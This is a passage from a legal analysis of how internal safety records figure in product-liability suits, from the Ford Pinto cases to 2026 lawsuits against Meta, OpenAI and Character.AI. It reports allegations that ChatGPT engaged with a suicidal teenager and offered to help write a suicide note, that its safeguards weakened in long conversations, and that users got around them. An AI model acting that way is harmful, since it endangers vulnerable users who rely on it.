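The best-known American case about such documents began on 28 May 1972, when Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

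Much of the evidence came from Ford's own crash tests. Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle to suit the car's styling, with only 9 or 10 inches of crush space to absorb a crash. In tests at about 21 miles per hour, tanks punctured and leaked. Ford had also tested alternatives, which helped to prove that a safer design was feasible. A tank with a rubber bladder inside did not leak at 21 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. According to the evidence, a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 per car and made the tank safe in a collision with a Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

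The crash tests alone did not prove that senior managers had seen the results, so the plaintiffs relied heavily on Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme. Copp testified that the company's highest managers knew the tank was vulnerable and fixes were cheap, but went ahead with the car to save money. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Copp also testified that Ford had forced him out for speaking up about safety. Ford denied this and blamed his absences and poor work. The appeals court considered the testimony about his departure relevant to malice because it suggested how management regarded safety.

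The most damaging financial document was Exhibit 125, a report that Ford managers discussed in April 1971. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to add either a bladder or a protective "flak suit" to the tanks of all Ford cars. The delay would save $20.9 million, and the parts would cost $4 to $8 per car. The Pinto had been on sale since 1970, so the report cannot explain the original design. But Ford built Gray's car in October 1971, six months after the meeting, and the court thought jurors could reasonably infer that managers had postponed a known remedy to increase profits.

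Ford objected that some of the documents concerned different problems or different cars. In one filmed crash test, the pipe leading into the tank had torn loose, which did not happen in Gray's car. The court allowed the film because the test had also punctured the tank and showed that Ford knew of that defect. It also allowed a cost study for another car that Ford planned to build four years later, because Copp testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto. By similar reasoning, a court could admit a test of one AI model as evidence about another if an expert can explain why the result applies to both.

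### The memo the jury did not see

Many people remember a different document as the "Pinto memo". In 1973 two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, estimated that preventing certain fuel leaks would cost $137 million and bring benefits worth only $49.5 million. They valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each and added smaller sums for burns and damaged vehicles. *Mother Jones* magazine published the calculation in 1977, and it became a symbol of a company unwilling to spend $11 per car to protect its customers from fires.

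Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo concerned leaks when cars roll over, while Gray's car had been hit from behind. It covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States, about 12.5 million a year, including those of Ford's competitors. Ford wrote it as a comment on a rule proposed by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, which had supplied the $200,000 figure. Ford's employees were not comparing the costs of repairs and lawsuit settlements. The memo was never in evidence at Grimshaw's trial.

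Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was fairly typical for a small car of its time, though it did somewhat worse in rear-end crashes that caused fires. None of this clears Ford in Grimshaw's case. The jury had the crash tests, Copp's testimony and Exhibit 125, which did concern delaying a safety improvement in Ford's own cars. The appeals court may have added to the confusion by describing Ford's decision as a cost-benefit analysis that balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

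*Grimshaw* is also a less useful guide to what a California jury could do today. In 1987 the state tightened its definition of malice and began to require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, whereas a preponderance had been enough in *Grimshaw*. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Pinto jury's punitive award was about 50 times the compensation before it was reduced to less than one and a half times.

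### Do jurors punish companies for doing the sums?

The story of the Pinto memo suggests that jurors punish companies for putting a price on life. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist then at Harvard, tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about a carmaker whose faulty electrical system caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $400 for each of 40,000 cars.

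In the basic version, the company had thought there might be some risk but had not expected it to be significant. In other versions, it had estimated the deaths and compared them with the cost of the redesign. One company valued each life at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded each victim's family. Another used the federal regulator's figure of $3 million. In both cases, the redesign cost more than the value placed on the four lives it would save, which was $3.2 million by the lower figure and $12 million by the higher one.

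Most participants wanted punitive damages in every version, and awards tended to be higher against companies that had done the analysis. They were higher still when the company had valued a life at $3 million, even though that was a greater value than the other companies had used. Viscusi suggests that the figure served as an anchor, and that jurors who wanted to teach the company a lesson looked for a sum larger than the one it had already considered.

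This is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to analyse risks carefully, and it gives some support to Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages them from investigating. But the company in the basic version, besides making no calculation, did not think the risk was significant. Participants may therefore have punished the other companies for knowing that people would die, as punitive damages law allows, and not for making the calculation. This doesn't explain the more troubling result, that a higher value of life led to higher awards.

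A related experiment supports this. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and his colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if the administrator then chose to save the child. The experiment did not involve a lawsuit, but it suggests that some people object to weighing money against a life whatever the outcome.

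A memo can also seem to have predicted an accident more clearly once the accident has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants whether a city should pay for an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris might block the river and cause a flood. Both groups of participants had to treat the operator as worth paying for if the annual chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. One group considered the question in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, and 24 percent favored the precaution. The other considered similar evidence at a mock trial after a flood, and 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it.

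Kamin and Rachlinski's instructions to a third group warned them about hindsight and asked them to consider how events might have turned out otherwise. This made almost no difference, and 56 percent of the group found the city negligent. But Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington (1998) found that hindsight influenced mock jurors much less when the defence lawyer's closing argument urged them not to judge the decision by its result. A developer's lawyer can therefore reduce the influence of hindsight, though this may be harder when defending an alarming memo than a decision about a bridge.

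Hindsight can affect punitive damages too. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne (1999) gave people eligible for jury service a case about a railway on a dangerous stretch of mountain track. When no accident had happened, about a third thought the railway should have to stop running trains there. When told that a train had derailed and polluted a river, about two-thirds favoured punitive damages. Viscusi later put a version of the case to judges, who were much less inclined to punish the company. Their views matter because judges can strike out a jury's award or reduce it, as the trial judge did in *Grimshaw*.

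All these experiments have serious limits. Participants in Viscusi's study read a short summary, heard no witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski tested a case about a city's negligence that included no incriminating memo. Real juries also award punitive damages far less often than mock jurors do. In a federal survey of American state courts, only about 5 percent of plaintiffs who won civil trials in 2005 received them, though few of those trials would have involved a company that had estimated how many of its customers would die.

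Exxon partly funded a large programme of research on punitive damages that included Viscusi's and Hastie's work, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to a $5 billion punitive award against the company. When the US Supreme Court reviewed that case in 2008, it declined to rely on the research because of the funding. The funding does not prove the results wrong, but it makes independent replication more important than it is for most research.

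### The social media trials of 2026

Juries in several recent trials have seen technology companies' own research. The plaintiffs accused Meta, Google and other companies of designing social media to keep children hooked. Federal law protects websites from many claims about what their users post, so the plaintiffs focused on design features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

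The companies had written a great deal about these features. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* takes its title from a message in which a Meta researcher told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug". In a 2016 email about live video, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that telling parents about their teenagers' broadcasts would probably ruin the product. An internal YouTube discussion suggested that accounts that children held in breach of its rules went undetected for an average of 938 days. A YouTube spokesperson called the slide about this a cherry-picked view of the company's safety work.

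The plaintiffs in the federal litigation also compared what Meta knew with what it published. According to their brief, Meta's researchers found that 3.1 percent of Facebook users had severe problems controlling their use and another 55 percent had mild ones. Meta published only an estimate that at most 3.1 percent of American users experienced "problematic use". A plaintiff can use such a gap to argue that the company concealed a danger, which is more serious than failing to prevent it. Meta replied that the lawsuits oversimplify young people's mental health. The two sides also disputed whether Meta could withhold its lawyers' advice to its researchers.

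Jurors saw only some of these documents. In his opening statement at the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, described Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had conducted with the University of Chicago. He told the jury that teenagers who had suffered trauma or stress were more vulnerable to compulsive use, and that parental controls made little difference. He also showed them the "pushers" message and Google documents that compared some Google products to a casino. The survey helped to prove that Meta could foresee harm to vulnerable children and weakened any argument that parents could prevent it, but it could not prove that Instagram had harmed this plaintiff.

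The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

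A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for harming children's mental health and safety. The penalties are payable to the state, so they are not comparable to Kaley's punitive damages. Meta said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that investors seemed unconcerned by the two sums, which total $942 million. Meta had made a profit of about $60 billion the year before.

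The largest of the youth cases never reached a verdict. In August, 29 states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. About a week later, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and limit children's time on its platforms, settling the claims of 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, notes that this was a fraction of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta also settled with the next plaintiff in Los Angeles in October, during jury selection. Snap, the remaining defendant, settled soon afterwards.

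An even larger sum came from a separate New Mexico case about how Facebook had described its privacy protections and content moderation. A jury found 43,899,720 wilful violations of a consumer-protection law, each with a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of about $219 billion. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. The case depended on misleading statements, not on proof that a particular person had been injured. It suggests that an AI developer could also owe large sums if its public claims differ from its internal records.

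The Los Angeles verdict cannot show how much the "pushers" message influenced the jury. Jurors answer questions such as whether a company was negligent and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, but they do not have to give reasons. This jury heard witnesses and saw documents over five weeks, and it might have reached the same verdict without the message. In New Mexico, jurors also heard about investigators who had posed as children online. Isolating a document's effect would require an experiment that showed it to some jurors and not to others, which is why mock-jury studies are useful despite their limits.

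The punitive damages show a little more about the documents' effect. Under California's strict standard, the jury could hardly have awarded them without evidence of what people inside the companies knew. But the punitive award was no larger than the compensation, so the documents did not lead to anything like the Pinto jury's $125 million. The settlements show less. Meta may have been worried about its documents, but it also faced dozens of states, two recent defeats and the prospect of its chief executive testifying. People who sue AI developers already rely on the same kinds of internal messages and test results, and their settlements will be just as hard to interpret.

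### When a record of danger helps the company

A company can also use its records to show that it took a danger seriously, as Ford did in another Pinto trial. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in August 1978, when a van hit their 1973 Pinto from behind. Ford had announced a recall of the car in June. The relevant law had taken effect on 1 July, so the prosecutors had to concentrate on what Ford did in the 41 days before the crash. Ford presented evidence that it had spent those weeks hurrying to complete the recall, and the jury acquitted it in March 1980.

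The judge in Indiana had also excluded many of Ford's internal documents, but the cases differed in other ways that make it hard to tell whether Grimshaw won because his jury saw them. The Indiana prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the two sides disputed how fast the van had been going. Ford was also defending its conduct during a recall, while in Grimshaw's case it had to defend its decision to sell the car without a fix.

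*Loitz v. Remington Arms* (1990) is closer to a suit against an AI developer, because Remington had investigated reports of injuries and concluded that its product was not to blame. Ronald Loitz was hurt when the barrel of his Remington shotgun exploded, and a jury awarded him compensation plus $1.6 million in punitive damages. Remington had known of dozens of earlier explosions, and Loitz's lawyers argued that it had kept selling guns made of unsuitable steel despite them.

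Remington's staff had examined barrels from earlier accidents and concluded that the shooters had used ammunition with too much powder. The Supreme Court of Illinois struck out the $1.6 million in punitive damages because it found that the evidence did not show the flagrant disregard for safety that such damages require. A list of explosions with no sign of an investigation would have supported the opposite conclusion. A chatbot developer could make a similar argument if it had examined the logs of harmful conversations and honestly concluded that the users had bypassed its safeguards. It would need to show that someone had checked, and each new report that did not fit the explanation would weaken the argument.

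Remington still had to compensate Loitz because the jury had found the gun in this case unsafe, even though the company's investigation was evidence that it believed its guns were safe.

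## How safety records are used in lawsuits against AI developers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They had their son's chat logs but none of the company's internal files, so they relied heavily on what OpenAI had published. *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* quotes a system card, a blog post and three successive sets of rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI has responded by citing its own published documents.

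### A week of testing or several months?

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present a rival. The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. This allegation could be worth the most money, because punitive damages in California generally require malice by someone senior.

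In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI maintained that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing" and pointed to its public scorecard. The phrase describes the quality of the tests and does not raise the defence that nobody could have known of the danger. The scorecard has weaknesses as evidence of care. OpenAI published it with its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the 13 May launch, so it does not by itself prove what testing the company had finished by then. It also rates the wrong risks for this case. OpenAI's rules let it deploy a model only if the model scored "medium" or below on cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy, and a jury can learn little from those scores about how the model treats a suicidal teenager.

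Both sides may be right about how long the testing took. The Raines attribute the one-week figure to "reports", mainly a July 2024 Washington Post article about the catastrophic-risk tests run by OpenAI's preparedness team. A member of that team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, although the schedule had been "squeezed". The Raines quote only the remark about the schedule. Red-teaming took longer. According to the system card, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Those dates help OpenAI, but they also mean that red-teamers were still working six weeks after the model's public release. OpenAI can explain that some features, including a new voice mode, came out later.

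The one-week claim has since appeared in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes a version from that state's suit. The plaintiffs all seem to rely on the same press coverage, so the additional lawsuits probably don't corroborate the claim. To prove it, they will need the test plan, the launch calendar, messages to Altman, or testimony from the people who asked for more time.

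The complaints also quote an unnamed employee who said of the launch, "We basically failed at the process." A newspaper's account of what an employee said is hearsay. California courts also generally admit an employee's statement against a company only if the employee had authority to speak for it, a stricter rule than the federal one. A lawyer may still be able to use an employee's warning to show that managers received it, whether or not it was accurate.

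The Raines can also use the system card. In a passage on emotional reliance, mostly about voice conversations, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, and it called for research on how such effects might develop over time. OpenAI can present the passage as a sign of openness. But OpenAI published it a month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, so his parents can use it to argue that the company foresaw emotional dependence.

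### From a rushed test to a death

Even if a jury believed the one-week claim, the Raines could blame the rush for Adam's death only by showing that fuller testing would probably have exposed the fault and that OpenAI could then have fixed it in a way that saved him. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI revised its rules for the model in the meantime, so what it learned after May 2024 may matter more than the testing it skipped before then.

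The Raines' best evidence about the missing tests comes from another system card, which OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 to compare the new model with GPT-4o. When testers asked about self-harm instructions in a single question, GPT-4o handled every case correctly. In conversations with several exchanges, its score fell to 73.5 percent. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people use it for long conversations.

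That inference is plausible but incomplete, and the Raines write only that the card "suggests" it. A test published in 2025 does not prove that nobody tried something similar in 2024. It is stronger evidence that such a test was feasible in 2024, since simulating a conversation requires no scientific breakthrough. OpenAI may also reply that test designers choose difficult cases, so ordinary users would not have received harmful answers more than a quarter of the time.

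OpenAI published a blog post on the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported. The company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI knew of the problem while Adam was alive, but the post gives no date. They allege that OpenAI either found the flaw in its shortened tests and released the model anyway, or learned of it in the months after the release. Which of these happened would matter mainly for punitive damages.

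California law makes part of the Raines' task easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To prove that, OpenAI would need good test records as much as the Raines do.

The Raines propose a safer design in which ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide methods as firmly as it refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. Their lawyers cite what OpenAI told a judge in a copyright case about its training methods as evidence that the company knew how to build such refusals. OpenAI could answer that refusing to talk to a suicidal person carries risks that refusing to reproduce copyrighted text does not. The Raines cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended something in between, an immediate message that the chatbot is not human and that the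 user should contact someone they trust or a crisis line.

OpenAI's main reply, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), is that the full chat history shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard worked, but also that the software repeatedly detected a crisis while the conversations continued.

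In its court filing, OpenAI also blames "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*). In California the manufacturer has to prove this defence. That will be difficult because OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. It may do better with narrower arguments, such as that Adam got around particular safeguards.

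The two sides also disagree about how much of the chat log matters. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the original lawsuit had quoted "selective portions" of the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

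### What does a company know when its software flags a user?

According to *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's software for detecting signs of self-harm flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. The number flagged each week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The last photograph he sent, on the night he died, scored 0 percent even though it showed he was in immediate danger.

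These figures do not yet prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. The Raines describe systems that tracked him "in real-time", but they do not identify an employee who saw the results. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run the chat logs through it themselves. Discovery would have to show which scores OpenAI's systems recorded at the time and what happened to them.

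Automated warnings that no one read may be enough to prove negligence. A jury could reasonably ask why a company built software to detect users at risk and then let the conversations continue. Punitive damages would require evidence of what people knew and decided, for instance that senior managers knew the software flagged suicidal teenagers and decided that it should not interrupt them. The score of 0 percent suggests that the safeguard was defective, but it also weakens the claim that OpenAI knew about the emergency that night.

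The Raines also allege, "on information and belief", that internal reports showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users after May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they expect to prove but cannot yet. *Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025) goes further and alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT would cause depression and psychosis in some users. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, says the chatbot drew him into delusions that made him lose money and his reputation. Even if he can prove what the company knew, he may have trouble recovering damages for negligence without a physical injury.

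In February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the police but concluded that the account did not show a credible and imminent plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the flagged account and that some had urged managers to contact the police. Families have sued OpenAI in British Columbia and California.

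The ban makes it hard for OpenAI to deny that it knew the account was worrying. The families must still prove that OpenAI's employees could have foreseen the attack eight months before it happened, and that calling the police would probably have prevented it. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. In British Columbia, the Apology Act prevents the families from using an apology as an admission of fault.

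Plaintiffs also have to establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. American courts usually do not require a party to protect one person from another unless it has a special relationship with either of them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a woman. It is an open question whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users. Plaintiffs can partly avoid that question by arguing that the chatbot encouraged the violence, since they would then be suing over harm from OpenAI's own product and not just its failure to intervene.

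OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Tumbler Ridge record weakens only the first argument, because a company can know a great deal about a dangerous user and still have no legal duty to report that user.

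Plaintiffs also use figures about ChatGPT's users in general. The Raines quote Altman's estimate, from a September 2025 interview, that about 1,500 people a week probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. Altman multiplied the world's weekly suicides by the share of people who use ChatGPT; he did not take the number from company logs. The following month, OpenAI published a better-founded estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

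Neither figure shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, and a service with 800 million users would have many users in crisis whatever its design. Both figures appeared after Adam's death, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was alive. They are more useful to people injured later, because OpenAI can no longer say it did not realise how common such conversations were.

### Rules and assurances as broken promises

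OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The Raines cite its history to argue that the company deliberately removed a safeguard. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, which instructed the model to give distressed users "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off the Model Spec's list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

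The guidelines' wording does not fully support the Raines' account. The Raines describe the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of self-harm, but the guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. In both later versions, OpenAI instructed the model to offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version also included a rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The Raines answer that the instruction to keep talking undermined these protections. The wording also does not show why OpenAI made the changes, though drafts and internal messages could. The Raines say OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but it may have thought that a flat refusal would make a suicidal person feel rejected.

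The same document can support two different claims. Plaintiffs can argue that the rules were dangerous and ChatGPT harmed Adam by following them, or that the rules were sound and ChatGPT harmed him by breaking them, for example when it offered to help him write a suicide note. The second theory resembles a claim that OpenAI broke a promise, but OpenAI made no misrepresentation if it described its intentions honestly. The product claims depend little on which theory is right, because a jury can find a chatbot defective under either one.

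The Raines also accuse OpenAI of neglecting its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy behind the scorecard. They say it required extensive evaluation by highly qualified professionals and outside auditors for "high-risk systems". If that requirement applied only to models rated high, OpenAI can easily reply that it rated GPT-4o medium. And because the framework was about catastrophic risks, breaching it would be weak evidence of how much care OpenAI took with suicidal users.

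The Carrier and Lines suits rely on a personal promise by Altman, which they accuse OpenAI of breaking by rushing out GPT-4o. But Altman made the promise after the launch. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned a few days after GPT-4o came out and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was "committed to doing it", which could only have been a promise about what OpenAI would do next.

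*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* includes a separate claim for negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and then performing it carelessly. Courts usually look for reliance or added danger, and the phrase "committed to doing it" is too vague to help much in proving either. A specific assurance to users, such as a statement that ChatGPT would direct them to human help in a crisis, would support the claim better.

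State attorneys general have an easier route, because consumer-protection law lets them challenge misleading statements without proving that a particular person relied on them and was harmed. On 1 June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The department accuses the company of collecting data from children "with no parental oversight" and of knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous, and begins its complaint by disputing OpenAI's page about its parental controls. Florida wants a court order to stop the alleged practices. The act also allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users.

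Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission is looking into similar questions.

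The states will have to identify statements that would mislead a reasonable consumer. A general claim that ChatGPT is safe may be too vague, but a description of what parental controls do is easy to check. The Raines say a Washington Post reporter got around the controls within minutes. If OpenAI's own tests had found that weakness while its website advertised the controls, a state could use the test results against the company without connecting them to any child's injury.

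### What courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In July she refused to let the defendants appeal early, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes.

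The ruling matters for safety records because a case that survives a motion to dismiss can proceed to full discovery and trial. Conway did not assess any safety records herself, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Other judges, including those in California, can disagree with her about what counts as a product. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide what the companies knew in these cases.

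The litigation against OpenAI is larger and further from an end. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, announced three new suits in October. One of them, over the death of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, is among 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage similar cases, so a document OpenAI hands over in one may be useful in many. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. *Raine* appears to have had no verdict or announced settlement by early December 2026.

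| Record | Main use in the lawsuits | What is already public | What is still only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scorecard and system card | Care, by OpenAI | OpenAI published both after the launch | Altman cut the testing short over staff objections |
| GPT-5 system card | Knowledge, by the Raines | GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent in longer conversations | OpenAI had not tested such conversations before releasing GPT-4o |
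| Scores for Adam's messages | Knowledge, by the Raines | The Raines have published the figures | OpenAI's systems recorded them at the time and the company ignored them |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Knowledge, by the families | OpenAI banned the account and did not call the police | A call would have prevented the shooting |
| Model Spec | Knowledge and broken promise, by the Raines | The wording changed in 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI changed it to keep users engaged, and this contributed to Adam's death |
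| Statements about child safety | Broken promise, by the states | OpenAI advertised its protections | The statements misled consumers |

No court appears to have ruled yet on how much weight to give a system card or safety framework in an injury case against an AI developer. The first such ruling may well be about whether a jury can see the document at all, since Hurwitz and Lu repeatedly found that dispute in older cases about standards. In *Raine*, the family could ask the judge to exclude OpenAI's scorecard, arguing that a rating for biological and cyber risks would only distract jurors from how the model responded to their son. OpenAI could make much the same objection to the Raines' evidence about the rushed week, because the preparedness team's tests that week were also for catastrophic risks.

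## Which records can be withheld, and what happens when they are missing

A developer that is sued can lawfully withhold some of its records from the plaintiff. American courts recognise two main grounds for doing so. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Most safety tests fall outside both, because developers run them mainly to find out how a model behaves.

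### Why the developer ran the test

A company that claims privilege has to prove that it applies. Judges look at who ordered the work, what it was for and who received the result, and the purpose usually matters most.

In the earlier example, the developer's engineers tested its chatbot in 200 simulated conversations about medicines to decide whether it was ready for release. Their four-page report is therefore not privileged, and copying in the legal department or typing "privileged" at the top would not make it so.

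Suppose the user with liver failure threatens to sue, and the developer's outside lawyers hire a testing firm to repeat the conversations so they can judge how strong the claim is. If the firm reports only to the lawyers, the developer has a good argument for withholding the report. The argument gets weaker if the lawyers pass the report to the engineers fixing the filter, because the company is then using it to improve the product.

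In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The plaintiff cannot demand an email in which an engineer asks the lawyers for advice about the 6 failures in 200 conversations, but can question the engineer under oath about how often the model failed and ask for the logs of the original test. The testing firm's results are harder to get because, under the federal rules, a plaintiff can rarely question an expert whom the other side hired only to prepare for a lawsuit and does not plan to call as a witness.

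A plaintiff can sometimes overcome work-product protection, but must show a substantial need for the material and undue hardship in getting an equivalent elsewhere, according to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. For AI, this may depend on whether the tested version of the model is still online, since the plaintiff's expert could then repeat the test. If the developer has replaced that version, the withheld report may contain the only good measurement of the model that injured the user, and a judge has more reason to order the report's release.

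A company can also lose privilege by relying on legal advice in its defence. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Google to produce parts of its lawyers' instructions on preserving documents. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the instructions were privileged, but Google had waived the privilege by using them to defend itself against a request for sanctions. A developer that tells a jury its lawyers approved a release may likewise have to disclose what the lawyers wrote.

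### Lessons from data-breach reports

The closest precedents are cases in which hackers stole a company's customer data. These companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, hoping the investigators' report will be privileged, but judges have often ordered them to hand it over.

In 2019 a data breach at Capital One, a bank, exposed the data of about 100 million people. The bank already had the security firm Mandiant on retainer, and after the breach its outside lawyers signed a further agreement with Mandiant for much the same services. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia held that Mandiant's report on the breach was not protected work product. Litigation was likely when Mandiant wrote the report, but the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Capital One had also paid Mandiant's retainer from a business budget and shared the report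 with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

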